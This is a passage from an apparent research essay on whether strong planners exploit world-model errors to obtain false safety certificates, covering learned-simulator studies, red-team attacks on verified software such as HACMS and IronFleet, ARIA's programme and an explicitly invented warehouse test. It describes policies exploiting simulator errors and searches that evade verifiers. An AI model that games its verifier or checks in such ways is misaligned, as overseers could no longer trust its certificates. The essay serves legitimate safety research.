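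Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, argue that policies trained this way learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Small mistakes grow because the model predicts each set of frames partly from its own earlier predictions. Errors also arise because the policy changes during training and begins to make movements that were rare in the model's data. In one example, the model shows a robot grasping an object, but the same attempt fails in reality, so training would reward the policy for a failed grasp.

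WoVR, their method for limiting this, starts some imagined attempts close to the difficult moment in a task, so the model has fewer steps in which to go wrong. It also updates the world model once during training, using new attempts by the improved policy. The researchers compared it with WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a learned simulator without these measures. The table gives success rates in the benchmark's ordinary simulator and on two robot arms. In the simulated tests, the starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task.

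| | Before training | After WMPO | After WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks, average | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Long simulated tasks | 13.8% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| Franka robot arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX robot arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Training in an imperfect model never lowered success in these comparisons. At worst it had no effect, and that was on the long tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to build up. WorldArena 2.0, a benchmark for world models, also found that training in imperfect models could improve results in the native simulator. These findings count against a strong version of the critics' claim, that errors in the model routinely make optimisation harmful.

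These results are weaker evidence about certificates, because a policy can succeed more often and still cause a rare accident that the model fails to predict, which would hardly change the success rate. WoVR's better results also cannot show how much exploitation its safeguards prevented, because it also used a larger and more accurate video model than WMPO.

*World Models Dream of Success*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, reports that world models predicted success for action sequences that fail. This error matters more for certificates because a verifier that relied on such a model could approve those sequences. A collection of failed sequences can show that the error exists, but not how often a stronger planner would choose one.

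### Planners, margins and horizons in one learned model

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) comes closest to the test that would settle the dispute. It runs several planners in the same learned model, requires their plans to keep a safety margin, and counts the accidents that occur outside the model.

In the easier task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards on the floor. The harder task adds vases that it must not touch. An episode ends at the first violation or after 1,000 steps. Younger trained the world models on about 0.9 million recorded steps for the easier task and 1.15 million for the harder one, and the planners could not collect more data.

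The model predicts the robot's next state and its distance from the nearest obstacle. Let h be the predicted distance minus a chosen margin. The planner has to satisfy

h(next step) ≥ 0.95 × h(this step)

at every step of the plan, so the robot can use up at most 5 per cent of its remaining clearance at a time. The condition applies to predicted distances, which may be wrong.

Two of the planners, MPPI and CEM, work by sampling. They generate thousands of action sequences, keep the best eighth, generate more around those, and repeat this for six rounds. Successive convex programming (SCP), the planner that gives the study its name, replaces the model's equations near the current plan with simpler ones, solves the simpler problem, and repeats this up to 40 times. SCP follows the model's slopes, so it might find errors that random sampling misses. But it searches only near its starting point,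 so Younger also tested a combined planner, SCP+MPPI, which starts from a small sampled plan.

The main comparison used 240 episodes per planner, across both tasks and with margins from 0.1 to 0.5 metres. MPPI and CEM ran with enough samples to take about as much computing time as the combined planner.

| Planner | Episodes that ended in a violation |
|---|---|
| SCP+MPPI | 21% |
| MPPI | 25% |
| CEM | 25% |
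| SCP alone | 58% |

The small advantage of SCP+MPPI over the samplers could be chance. It disappears when all six models that Younger trained for this planning horizon are included, with differences of −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. SCP alone was clearly more dangerous, by 37 percentage points in the main comparison. Its return (the reward it collected) was not clearly lower, so it is hard to call it simply a weaker planner.

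Younger also ran the samplers with 512 sequences per round, 128 times fewer than in the table. This is the study's best test of search strength, since only the number of candidates changes. In the easier task, MPPI's violation rate rose from 23 per cent with fewer samples to 24 per cent with more, and CEM's rose from 18 to 26 per cent. The rates in the harder task hardly changed. With 120 episodes at each setting, CEM's rise is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance, although critics would expect a rise like this.

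**Violations without a warning.** Most violations are poor evidence about certificates, because they followed plans that a verifier would have rejected. Between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that broke the safety condition in the model. The planners had no backup controller, so they carried out their best plan even when it failed the check. A violation followed within ten steps about once in 2,000 steps after a plan that met the condition, and about once in 30 after one that did not. These rates hold for every planner except SCP alone, which did worse in both cases.

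The violations without a warning are the nearest equivalent to undetected unsafe plans. In 720 episodes per planner, the two samplers had 5 and 6 of these violations with the small number of samples, and 7 and 13 with the large number. SCP+MPPI had 12. Together, the samplers had 11 violations in 1,440 episodes with the small number and 20 in 1,440 with the large number. Critics predict such an increase with stronger search, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time if search strength made no difference. Detecting a difference of this size with 80 per cent power would take roughly 4,300 episodes per condition, about three times as many as Younger had.

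The match with undetected unsafe plans is also imperfect. The robot carries out only the first action of each plan before replanning, so a violation five steps later may come from a different plan than the one that passed.

**Wider margins.** In the easier task, widening the margin from zero to half a metre reduced the combined planner's violations from 57 to 7 per cent, which supports the proponents' claim that caution protects against model errors. But too much caution reduced the planner's return, which peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 with the widest margin.

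The harder task has 20 obstacles in a region four metres square. Violations fell from 37 per cent with no margin to 13 per cent with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43 per cent with a margin of 0.5 metres. With the widest margin, the optimiser failed to find an acceptable plan nearby on 26 per cent of steps, and the robot had to move anyway. A guaranteed-safe system would refuse to act in these cases, so if stopping is safe, too wide a margin would reduce its coverage instead of raising its accident rate.

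**Longer horizons.** Younger compared horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps in the easier task. Every planner had fewer violations at the longer horizons, although model errors do more damage over longer plans, according to the theory of the safe horizon. A longer horizon also lets the robot notice obstacles sooner. The study can't separate these effects because it used a different world model for each horizon and ran only 30 episodes for each planner and horizon.

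**Signs of exploitation.** Younger also measured exploitation directly, by subtracting the return each executed plan earned from the return the model had predicted. A planner that exploits errors more should have a larger gap. The model overestimated returns by about the same amount for all four planners, between 2.05 and 2.19 at 10 steps and between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30. The gap for the combined planner, SCP+MPPI, was within the samplers' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, a difference too small to mean anything. Younger concludes there is no evidence that SCP+MPPI exploits the model more than sampling does.

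This counts against the critics, because a different and more precise optimiser gained no extra advantage from the model's errors. Some of the optimism probably doesn't come from exploitation, since Younger deliberately trained the model's estimate of later rewards on the better outcomes in the data. The gap is also in return, and a plan can earn less than predicted without being unsafe. The robot has only two controls, so even the small sampler may have found most of the exploitable errors. Higher-dimensional actions, which Younger names as a next step, would test strong planners better.

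The study uses "certified" in a different sense, for a plan that meets the safety condition in the learned model and that no small change would improve. A plan can qualify even if the model is badly wrong. The study's formal error bound also covers only the difference between the learned model and the simpler equations that SCP solves, not the difference between the learned model and the world.

### A certificate for good decisions

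*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that does take the model's errors into account. The method, CURE, determines when a video world model can be trusted for choosing an action. It measures *regret*, the difference in value between the best available action and the chosen one, scaled so that the best action has a regret of 0 and a random action averages 1.

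For each alternative action b, the certificate is

Cert(b) = predicted advantage over b − ε̂ × D(b).

The predicted advantage is how much better the planner does, according to the model, than someone who always takes action b. The second term is subtracted to allow for error. It is the model's estimated error, ε̂, multiplied by D(b), which is large when the comparison depends on actions that are rare in the training data. The model passes if the resulting certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b. Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.3 and ε̂ is 0.1. If D(b) is 2, the certificate is 0.1, which passes. If D(b) is 6, it is −0.3, which fails unless the tolerance is unusually large. The researchers also apply a version of this test to single decisions.

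The certificate separated good decisions from bad ones quite well. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks across a table, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picture quality was a poor guide, as the 22 per cent of decisions that scored best on a standard measure of image accuracy had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

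Low regret does not prove safety, because it means only that the planner chose almost the best option available, and that option may still be dangerous. If three warehouse routes have collision risks of 5, 6 and 7 per cent and are otherwise equal, choosing the first has zero regret, but its risk is far above a limit of 0.1 per cent. The allowance for error is estimated from test clips and describes the model's typical error, which is much weaker than containment. The guarantee for a single decision compares the chosen action only with actions that the training data cover well enough.

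Kim and colleagues also varied the number of candidate actions, another measure of search strength. They controlled what share of the training clips departed from a single default action. When 5 per cent did, increasing the candidates from 16 to 128 reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with an ordinary world model, and from 0.39 to 0.18 with a model that gave extra weight to rare actions and to those the planner preferred. When only 0.5 per cent did, comparing more than 16 candidates brought no improvement, and the ordinary model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

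Stronger search therefore helped where the data were adequate and made little difference where they were poor. Critics would expect it to do harm with poor data, but a change of 0.02 is too small to support them. The planner was already making bad choices there with 16 candidates, so it had less room to get worse. The certificate appropriately passed only 4 per cent of these decisions, compared with 25 per cent when the data were better.

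## Results from verified systems under attack

Engineers have built software with machine-checked proofs and then let skilled people try to break it. The certificate is a proof that a program meets its specification, and the world model is a mathematical description of what the program depends on, such as the processor, the network and the disk. The attacker stands in for a strong planner with a hostile aim and looks for an input that causes harm despite the proof. Unlike the experiments on learned models, these cases have real certificates. The evidence is weak, however, because none of the researchers compared weak and strong attackers on the same verified system.

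### The HACMS aircraft

DARPA started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether mathematical proof could protect vehicles from remote hacking. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its tests on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. A *red team* of professional security testers first attacked the original vehicles. The testers had six weeks and all the documents and source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They locked out the quadcopter's operator in mid-flight and took control.

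According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually takes effect at the motors. In the second phase they added seL4, a small operating-system core proven able to keep two groups of programs apart. The security-critical programs ran in one partition and the unverified camera software ran in the other.

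| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, all documents and source code | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Quadcopter, phase 1 | The same | No successful attack |
| Quadcopter and helicopter, phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the camera partition | Attackers could wreck the camera software but not disrupt flight |
| Helicopter, phase 3 | Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in the camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

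Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that the attackers sat in on design meetings. The engineers repeated the camera test in flight, with two test pilots on board the helicopter, and the attackers again failed to get out of their partition. In the last phase, the researchers added a verified *geofence*, a runtime monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft within a set area.

Proponents can fairly cite these results. The attackers knew the whole design, wanted to do damage and, in the later tests, started from inside the system. The researchers had also said beforehand that the proofs were meant to stop attackers with complete knowledge of the system but no physical access to it, provided the hardware works as designed.

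The tests don't show how much of the protection came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, while the rebuilt one checked credentials and kept critical programs apart from the rest. An unverified quadcopter with the same features might have stopped many of the same attacks, but the red team wasn't given one to test. The accounts also come from DARPA and the people who ran the programme, and they report results for each test but not for each attempt. If we count the three six-week tests of rebuilt aircraft as independent trials, the lack of a successful attack in any of them shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such a team succeeds less than 63 per cent of the time.

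The proofs did not cover every way of causing a crash. An attacker could jam the radio to stop messages from arriving, or steal valid credentials and send commands that the quadcopter is proven to obey. The proofs also assumed that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, runs as ordinary software, so a program in the camera partition could in principle try it on a computer with vulnerable memory.

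The proofs also did not cover the air the helicopter flies through. HACMS tested models of software running on a computer, which are much easier to make complete than a model of a warehouse with people in it.

### Defects around the proofs

The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof is about 480,000 lines long and took 11 person-years. Because verification takes this much work, most systems will mix verified and unverified parts. Researchers who looked for bugs in verified software found most of them where verified and unverified parts meet.

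In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions, and suspected a bug in any compiler whose version gave a different result from the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning, but at the time the proof did not cover every stage.

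Csmith exposed six errors in CompCert's unverified first stage, all of which silently produced wrong code. In one case, the compiled program gave the wrong answer when it compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no size limit on a number in one instruction, although the real instruction has only 16 bits for it. CompCert therefore produced code that was correct under the model but could not be encoded for the real processor, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. In a planner test, the equivalent would be a false certificate that another check caught.

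Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage in six years of processor time. They found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler they tested, and that stage accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler. The test had gaps, since Csmith's programs contained no text strings, recursion or floating-point numbers.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They spent more than eight months reading code and running tests, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. They looked specifically for bugs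 in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, and found none. People reported 12 protocol bugs in four unverified systems within a year, but the researchers warn against comparing totals, because those systems are larger and have far more users.

Several of the bugs in these two studies resemble the wet floor example on a smaller scale, because the proof relied on an assumption that was not always true.

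| System | What the verified part relied on | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Any number fits in the instruction | The number needs more than 16 bits |
| Chapar | The network delivers every message once | A message gets lost or arrives twice |
| Verdi | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | A crash leaves an entry half-written |
| Verdi | The program never runs out of working memory | Updating a server that is 500,000 requests behind uses it all |

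In the last case, the crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. The proof did not cover memory use, so it gave no protection against the crash.

One of the tool bugs was worse, because it could have let any program pass, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's report only as far as the line giving the number of errors. If the prover had crashed, that number could be zero, with the crash message further down, so the build program treated the crash as a successful verification.

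The two studies found faults in assumptions, specifications, unverified code and tools, but none in the reasoning of a proof. This supports the proponents' claim that a proof holds wherever its premises do. It also supports the critics, because the premises failed under everyday events such as lost messages and half-written files, without anyone steering the system towards cases where they would fail.

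The location of the bugs is somewhat reassuring for proponents. Fonseca and colleagues observe that the connecting layer, the specification and the auxiliary tools usually amount to a few hundred lines, so engineers know where to look. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting layer. But three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers did not search the operating system or the hardware.

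### What stronger search finds

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or verifier hides it. For illustration, if one component in 100 contains a mistake and verification misses one mistake in 100, one component in 10,000 is both wrong and approved.

That calculation is reasonable for a programmer who makes honest mistakes. It isn't reasonable for a planner that revises its plan until the verifier accepts it, because each rejection removes a detectable mistake and leaves the undetectable ones. Fonseca and colleagues make the related point that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

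One of their own experiments gives a rough idea of how much search this takes. IronFleet's server ignores duplicate requests, so a command that arrives twice takes effect once, but the specification doesn't require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered program still passed verification. They also built a tool that makes random edits to chosen functions and submits each version to the verifier. For three functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 tries, respectively, to produce edits that disabled the protection and still passed.

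If the tries are independent, a search that stops after 100 tries has about a 23 per cent chance of finding the edit that takes 377 tries on average, and a search of 1,000 tries has a 93 per cent chance. For the edit that takes 8,015 tries on average, the chances are about 1 and 12 per cent. Failures rise steeply with the number of tries, as critics predict.

The gap was in the specification, though, so a perfect world model would not have closed it. IronFleet's developers disputed that it was a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include the property. The researchers already knew about the gap and aimed the tool at the relevant functions, so a search without that knowledge would probably take much longer.

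Yang and colleagues also compared searchers of different strength, but on unverified software. They ran Csmith and four older program generators for a week each, on identical machines, against several versions of GCC and LLVM, another popular compiler. The older generators found 9, 14, 20 and 33 distinct ways to crash the compilers, and Csmith found 86, so better search kept finding more bugs in unverified software. Running all five generators against CompCert would have shown whether stronger search also found more bugs there, but they report only Csmith's result. Csmith also generates programs at random and doesn't learn from earlier attempts, which makes it a weak stand-in for an intelligent attacker.

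### ARIA's change of plan

David Dalrymple, whose position paper gave guaranteed-safe AI its name, directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities the programme's method needed. In late 2025 he cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities would soon arrive without his funding.

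He also extended the programme's mathematical tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in critical infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. He cited HACMS as the precedent. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

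Dalrymple attributed the cancellation to the pace of AI progress, not a failed test, so it isn't evidence for either side. But the new direction takes the programme away from containment in physical settings, the hardest part of the dispute. A firewall runs on a machine whose designers specified its rules. Success with firewalls would therefore show less about a setting such as a warehouse, where people's movements follow no such specification.

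### Eight-week rounds of building and attacking

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build verified security software and for one central red team to attack it. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), begins with the growing strength of AI attackers. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Because these flaws were in unverified software, they show how good AI systems have become at finding mistakes, but not that they can break verified software.

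| | Building teams | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Three to six | One |
| Funding | About £2.5–3.5 million each | About £2–3 million |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Build the software and prove its properties | Watch the work and prepare attacks |
| Week 7 | | Attack, then report attempts, outcomes and evidence of any break |
| Week 8 | Study the report and choose the next target | |

The red team must be independent of the builders and use AI in its attacks. Projects were to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027. On that timetable, the first week of attacks falls in mid-October 2026, so no results are due before then.

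Under the call, the proofs are meant to stop attacks that work by sending data to a program. They don't cover deceiving staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers or physical side channels (clues such as a chip's power use). ARIA estimates that the attacks the proofs could stop account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. A strong attacker who faces a soundly verified program may switch to one of the other routes. ARIA still wants the red team to look for incomplete specifications, false assumptions and mistakes in deployment, where earlier researchers found most of the defects.

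One suggested target is the program that decides which devices may join a private network and which other devices each may reach. A team could prove that the program gives access only to authorised devices, but the proof would assume that whoever issues the devices' identities can be trusted. An attacker who obtained a false identity would get in even though the proof was correct.

ARIA also lists proof checkers as a possible target and expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any flaws in the checkers. A system that submits millions of candidate proofs needs the checker to make only one mistake. In a planner test, such a mistake would count as a verifier fault.

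### Turning the attacks into a curve

ARIA's programme, as currently planned, won't show how failures depend on the attacker's strength. Every eight weeks the builders choose a new target, usually a more ambitious one, and they learn from the last report, while the attackers' AI tools improve. If the red team breaks one system in ten at the start and three in ten a year later, the increase could be due to harder targets or stronger attackers.

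ARIA could separate the two by keeping unrepaired copies of the first-round systems and having the red team attack them again in every later round. In each round, several attackers would work on the same copy with the same access and time, without seeing one another's findings. They might be a simple automated tester, an older AI model, the newest model, and the newest model working with human experts. The red team would rank the attackers beforehand by how well they find known flaws in other software.

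The reports would need more detail than the call asks for. For each attacker, the red team would record every attempt, including failures, with the hours and computing power each one took. It would trace each break to the proof checker, the specification, a false assumption or an unverified part. Some copies could contain a planted error, to check that the attackers can find one.

Even with these changes, the sample would be small. Allowing for breaks, the timetable has room for about seven rounds, so six teams would produce 42 attacked systems. If the red team broke none of them, the upper limit on its success rate would still be about 7 per cent, and that figure would be an average across different systems and attackers who improve over time. Outside researchers could add to the data because ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, but they would also need the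 software, which the teams can keep private at first.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

A bet between Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, would extend this kind of test to a physical object, a mechanical lock. They made the bet after a public discussion in 2024. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 and Goldhaber $1,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a lock, if the proof doesn't show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist. The design has to be public, so that attackers can study it, and has to allow at least a thousand different keys with the same protection, although nobody has to make them all. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts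 fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far AI tools alone might get. At these stakes he needs about a 9 per cent chance of winning to break even, ignoring a neutral result, so by his own estimate the bet had become roughly fair at best. Unless he concedes, the bet stays open until at least the end of 2026.

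If nobody builds the lock, Hatfield-Dodds wins, but we learn very little about exploitation because there would be no certificate and no attacker. The lock may go unbuilt because the proof is too hard, because nobody pays for it, or because ordinary locks are good enough. Only the first reason would support the critics, and it would support their claim that verification is impractical for physical things, not their claim that strong planners defeat it.

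A lock that experts manage to pick would be more informative, provided somebody finds out why they succeeded. One participant in the discussion asked whether a custom-built device that opened the lock without damage, by some surprising mechanical action, would count as picking. If the proof's definition of picking left out such a device, the fault would be in the specification. If the definition included it but the metal parts had more play than the design allowed for, the fault would be in the world model, making the lock a physical example of what critics fear.

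A lock that survives would have resisted only one group of experts with the tools they brought. To test whether skill matters, the organisers would have to give the same locks to beginners, hobbyists and professionals, and record how long each person tried and which tools they used. Planting defects in a few of the locks would also help. If the professionals open the defective locks and the beginners don't, but nobody opens the sound ones, the proof has held up against attackers who had shown they could find a defect.

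## A complete test worked through

We can use the warehouse robot as the example for a complete test that combines real certificates, a known error and increasingly strong planners. The design below is illustrative, and all figures for the warehouse, including the results, are invented.

### The warehouse and its two models

A robot fetches a load from a shelf and carries it to a dock across a 20-by-20 grid. People also walk on some of the squares. Several ramps lead down to busy aisles. The robot should stop at the foot of a ramp and wait until the aisle is clear, but sometimes it slips and runs straight into the aisle. It hits any person who is there, and otherwise continues on its route.

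The certified model is an *interval Markov decision process*. It lists the possible states, the actions in each state and a range of probabilities for every outcome. For a state s, an action a and a next state s′, it gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and it allows every distribution P that adds up to 1 and satisfies

L(s, a, s′) ≤ P(s′) ≤ U(s, a, s′).

The reference environment has the same states and actions but one exact probability for each outcome.

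| Event | Certified model | Reference environment |
|---|---|---|
| Unloaded robot slips on a ramp | 0.1–0.2% | 0.15% |
| Loaded robot slips on a ramp | 0.1–0.2% | **2%** |
| Person is in the aisle when the robot slips | 5–10% | 8% |
| Robot hits a person on a shared floor square | 0.001–0.002% | 0.0015% |

The planted error is in the second row. Engineers could make this mistake by accident. If only one in 100 ramp crossings is made with a load, the average slip rate over all crossings is about 0.17 per cent, which is within the model's range.

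The specification allows at most a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a person on each trip. A real warehouse would need a far stricter limit, but this one makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

A probabilistic model checker can act as the verifier. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes 19 such programs, including PRISM, which is widely used, and Storm, which its developers built for speed and low memory use. PRISM can handle probability ranges, so it could check plans in the certified model, while Storm calculates the true risks in the reference environment. Using two separately written programs makes it less likely that one bug will corrupt both the certificate and the check on it. The calculation is also manageable for larger grids, because the time needed to check an interval model grows only polynomially with its size,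 according to a result cited in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

### One plan from proposal to failure

Suppose a planner compares 10,000 routes for one task. The shortest takes 20 moves and crosses three ramps and ten shared squares with the load on board. The shortest route without ramps takes 32 moves, so the planner submits the 20-move route.

The verifier works backwards from the dock and assumes the worst probabilities that the model allows. If W is the worst-case risk of the rest of the route after a ramp, s the slip probability and p the chance that somebody is in the aisle, the risk from the top of the ramp is

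s × p + (1 − s × p) × W.

The worst values are s = 0.2 per cent and p = 10 per cent, so each ramp adds about 0.02 per cent. Each shared square adds at most 0.002 per cent. The worst-case risk of the whole route is therefore about

3 × 0.02% + 10 × 0.002% = 0.08%,

which is below the limit, and the verifier issues a certificate.

In the reference environment, the loaded robot slips on 2 per cent of ramp crossings and finds a person in the aisle 8 per cent of the time, so each ramp adds 0.16 per cent. The true risk is about

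3 × 0.16% + 10 × 0.0015% = 0.495%,

or 0.494 per cent without rounding at each step. This is nearly five times the limit. A robot that makes this trip 200 times a day would hit somebody about once a day.

To confirm the cause, the experimenter corrects one row of the model, giving loaded robots a slip range of 1 to 3 per cent. Each ramp then adds 0.3 per cent in the worst case, the total comes to about 0.92 per cent, and the verifier rejects the plan. The experimenter records one undetected unsafe plan caused by a model error.

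### The planner ladder

The same certified model then faces a series of planners.

| What changes | Settings | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 random routes | The planner scores whole trips |
| Horizon | 5, 10, 20 and 40 moves | 1,000 candidates |
| Competence | A small language model, a medium one and the strongest available | 20 submissions to the verifier |

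In the first row, the planner submits all its candidates and carries out the fastest one the verifier certifies. In the second, it compares only the opening moves of each route, then follows a fixed rule to complete the trip along the main aisles. On the three-ramp route, the robot must move six squares away from the dock before the ramps save any time, so a planner that looks five moves ahead has no reason to choose it. The planner uses the same certified model at every horizon, unlike in Younger's study.

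Language models may know about dangers that the certified model leaves out, so the experimenter can run each one on two descriptions of the same warehouse, one that calls the ramps "ramps" and one that calls them "surface 7". If failures are rarer when the ramps are called "ramps", the planner's own knowledge is preventing some of them. The experimenter also gives each language model one ordinary run and one hostile run, and compares the results with those of a search planner with 20 candidates, at the same number of submissions.

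The experimenter first ranks all the planners by strength by having them solve tasks in error-free warehouses. The language models must have no access to the verifier's code or to the reference environment. If one of them altered the verifier's output, that would be a serious failure, but the experimenter would learn nothing from it about errors in the world model.

### Three controls

The whole ladder runs again in three variations that should show no effect of planner strength.

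When the model has no error, the loaded robot's true slip rate is 0.15 per cent, so every probability lies inside its range. The containment proof then rules out false certificates, and even one false certificate would point to a bug in the verifier, the reference environment or the code that connects them.

Loaded robots still slip on 2 per cent of crossings, but the experimenter makes the ramps slower to cross in both models until routes with ramps have the same spread of travel times as routes without them, so the error brings no gain. The failure rate should then stay at the rate for a single random route.

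**Random choice among certified plans.** The planner generates up to 100,000 candidate routes, gets certificates for many of them, and picks a certified route at random instead of the fastest. Its failure rate should also match that of a single random route. If it does, and the ordinary planner's failure rate rises, then the rise comes from preferring fast routes rather than from generating many.

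### Wider ranges

Proponents would object that a slip range of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is reckless, so the next condition widens the ranges. Because the engineers don't know where the error is, they multiply the upper limit of every hazard in the model by the same factor.

| Route | Worst-case risk, original ranges | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 3 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ramps, 10 shared squares | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.60% | 0.49% |
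| One ramp, 14 shared squares | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.26% | 0.18% |
| No ramps, 24 shared squares | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.04% |

With a factor of 1.5, the verifier rejects the three-ramp route but still certifies the one-ramp route, which is also unsafe. With a factor of 2, it rejects both and narrowly certifies the safe route, whose exact figure is 0.096 per cent. With a factor of 3, it rejects all three. Containment still fails on the ramps with a factor of 2, because the doubled range for slips ends at 0.4 per cent, far below the true 2 per cent. At that factor, a route with one ramp and four shared squares would still get a false certificate, and a strong planner may find it.

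Engineers can also make a model cautious only where they lack data. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to learn such a model from records of successful trips. If a condition held every time somebody took an action, the learner treats it as a requirement for that action. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B to fetch a package. After one record, the learner allows this drive only when the package is waiting at B. After a second record, with the package elsewhere, it drops the requirement. Stern and Juba prove that every plan that works in the learned model also works in the world, whichever planner produced it.

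The drawback is that some tasks remain unsolved until there are enough records. For one truck, one package and three places, about 7,300 records are enough, by their formula, to give a 95 per cent chance of a model that solves at least 95 per cent of tasks. Far fewer might be enough, since the formula covers the worst case.

In the warehouse, this rule would block the planted error at first. If robots have crossed ramps only when empty, being empty remains a requirement, so no planner can get a loaded crossing approved. But one successful loaded crossing removes the requirement, and 98 per cent of loaded crossings succeed. Stern and Juba's proof assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state, so their guarantee doesn't cover robots that sometimes slip. They leave actions with chance outcomes to future work.

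A method that does allow for noisy data comes from Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. An *adaptive shield* overrides a controller's unsafe choices, and it relaxes as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. The slope's effect on acceleration, f, can change by at most k per metre. An upper limit f̄ᵢ at position xᵢ therefore gives a limit anywhere else:

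f(x) ≤ f̄ᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|.

If the limit is 0.10 metres per second squared at one point and k is 0.002, the limit 20 metres further on is 0.14. The shield assumes the worst slope within the limit, so better measurements let the train brake later. Experts prove the shield safe once, for all values of the limit, and the system fills in the values while it runs.

An adaptive version of the warehouse model could start with an upper limit of 3 per cent for loaded slips. Lowering that to 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,500 loaded crossings without a slip. If the true rate is 2 per cent, a slip is practically certain to happen before then, and the range stays wide. The model loses this protection if the software pools loaded and unloaded crossings, as the engineers did.

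### Two independently built models

In this condition, a second team builds its own model without seeing the first, and a plan may run only if the verifier certifies it in both. If the second team gives loaded robots a slip range that includes 2 per cent, the verifier will reject plans that depend on the first team's error about slip. It will also reject plans that depend on any errors elsewhere in the second model, unless the first model shares them.

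The benefit therefore depends on how often both teams make the same mistake. For example, both might rely on the manufacturer's slip tests, which used empty robots. The experimenter can control the overlap by planting the ramp error in both models in none, a tenth or all of the tasks. If both models have the error in a tenth of the tasks, no planner can raise the failure rate much above 10 per cent, but the second model gives no protection in those tasks.

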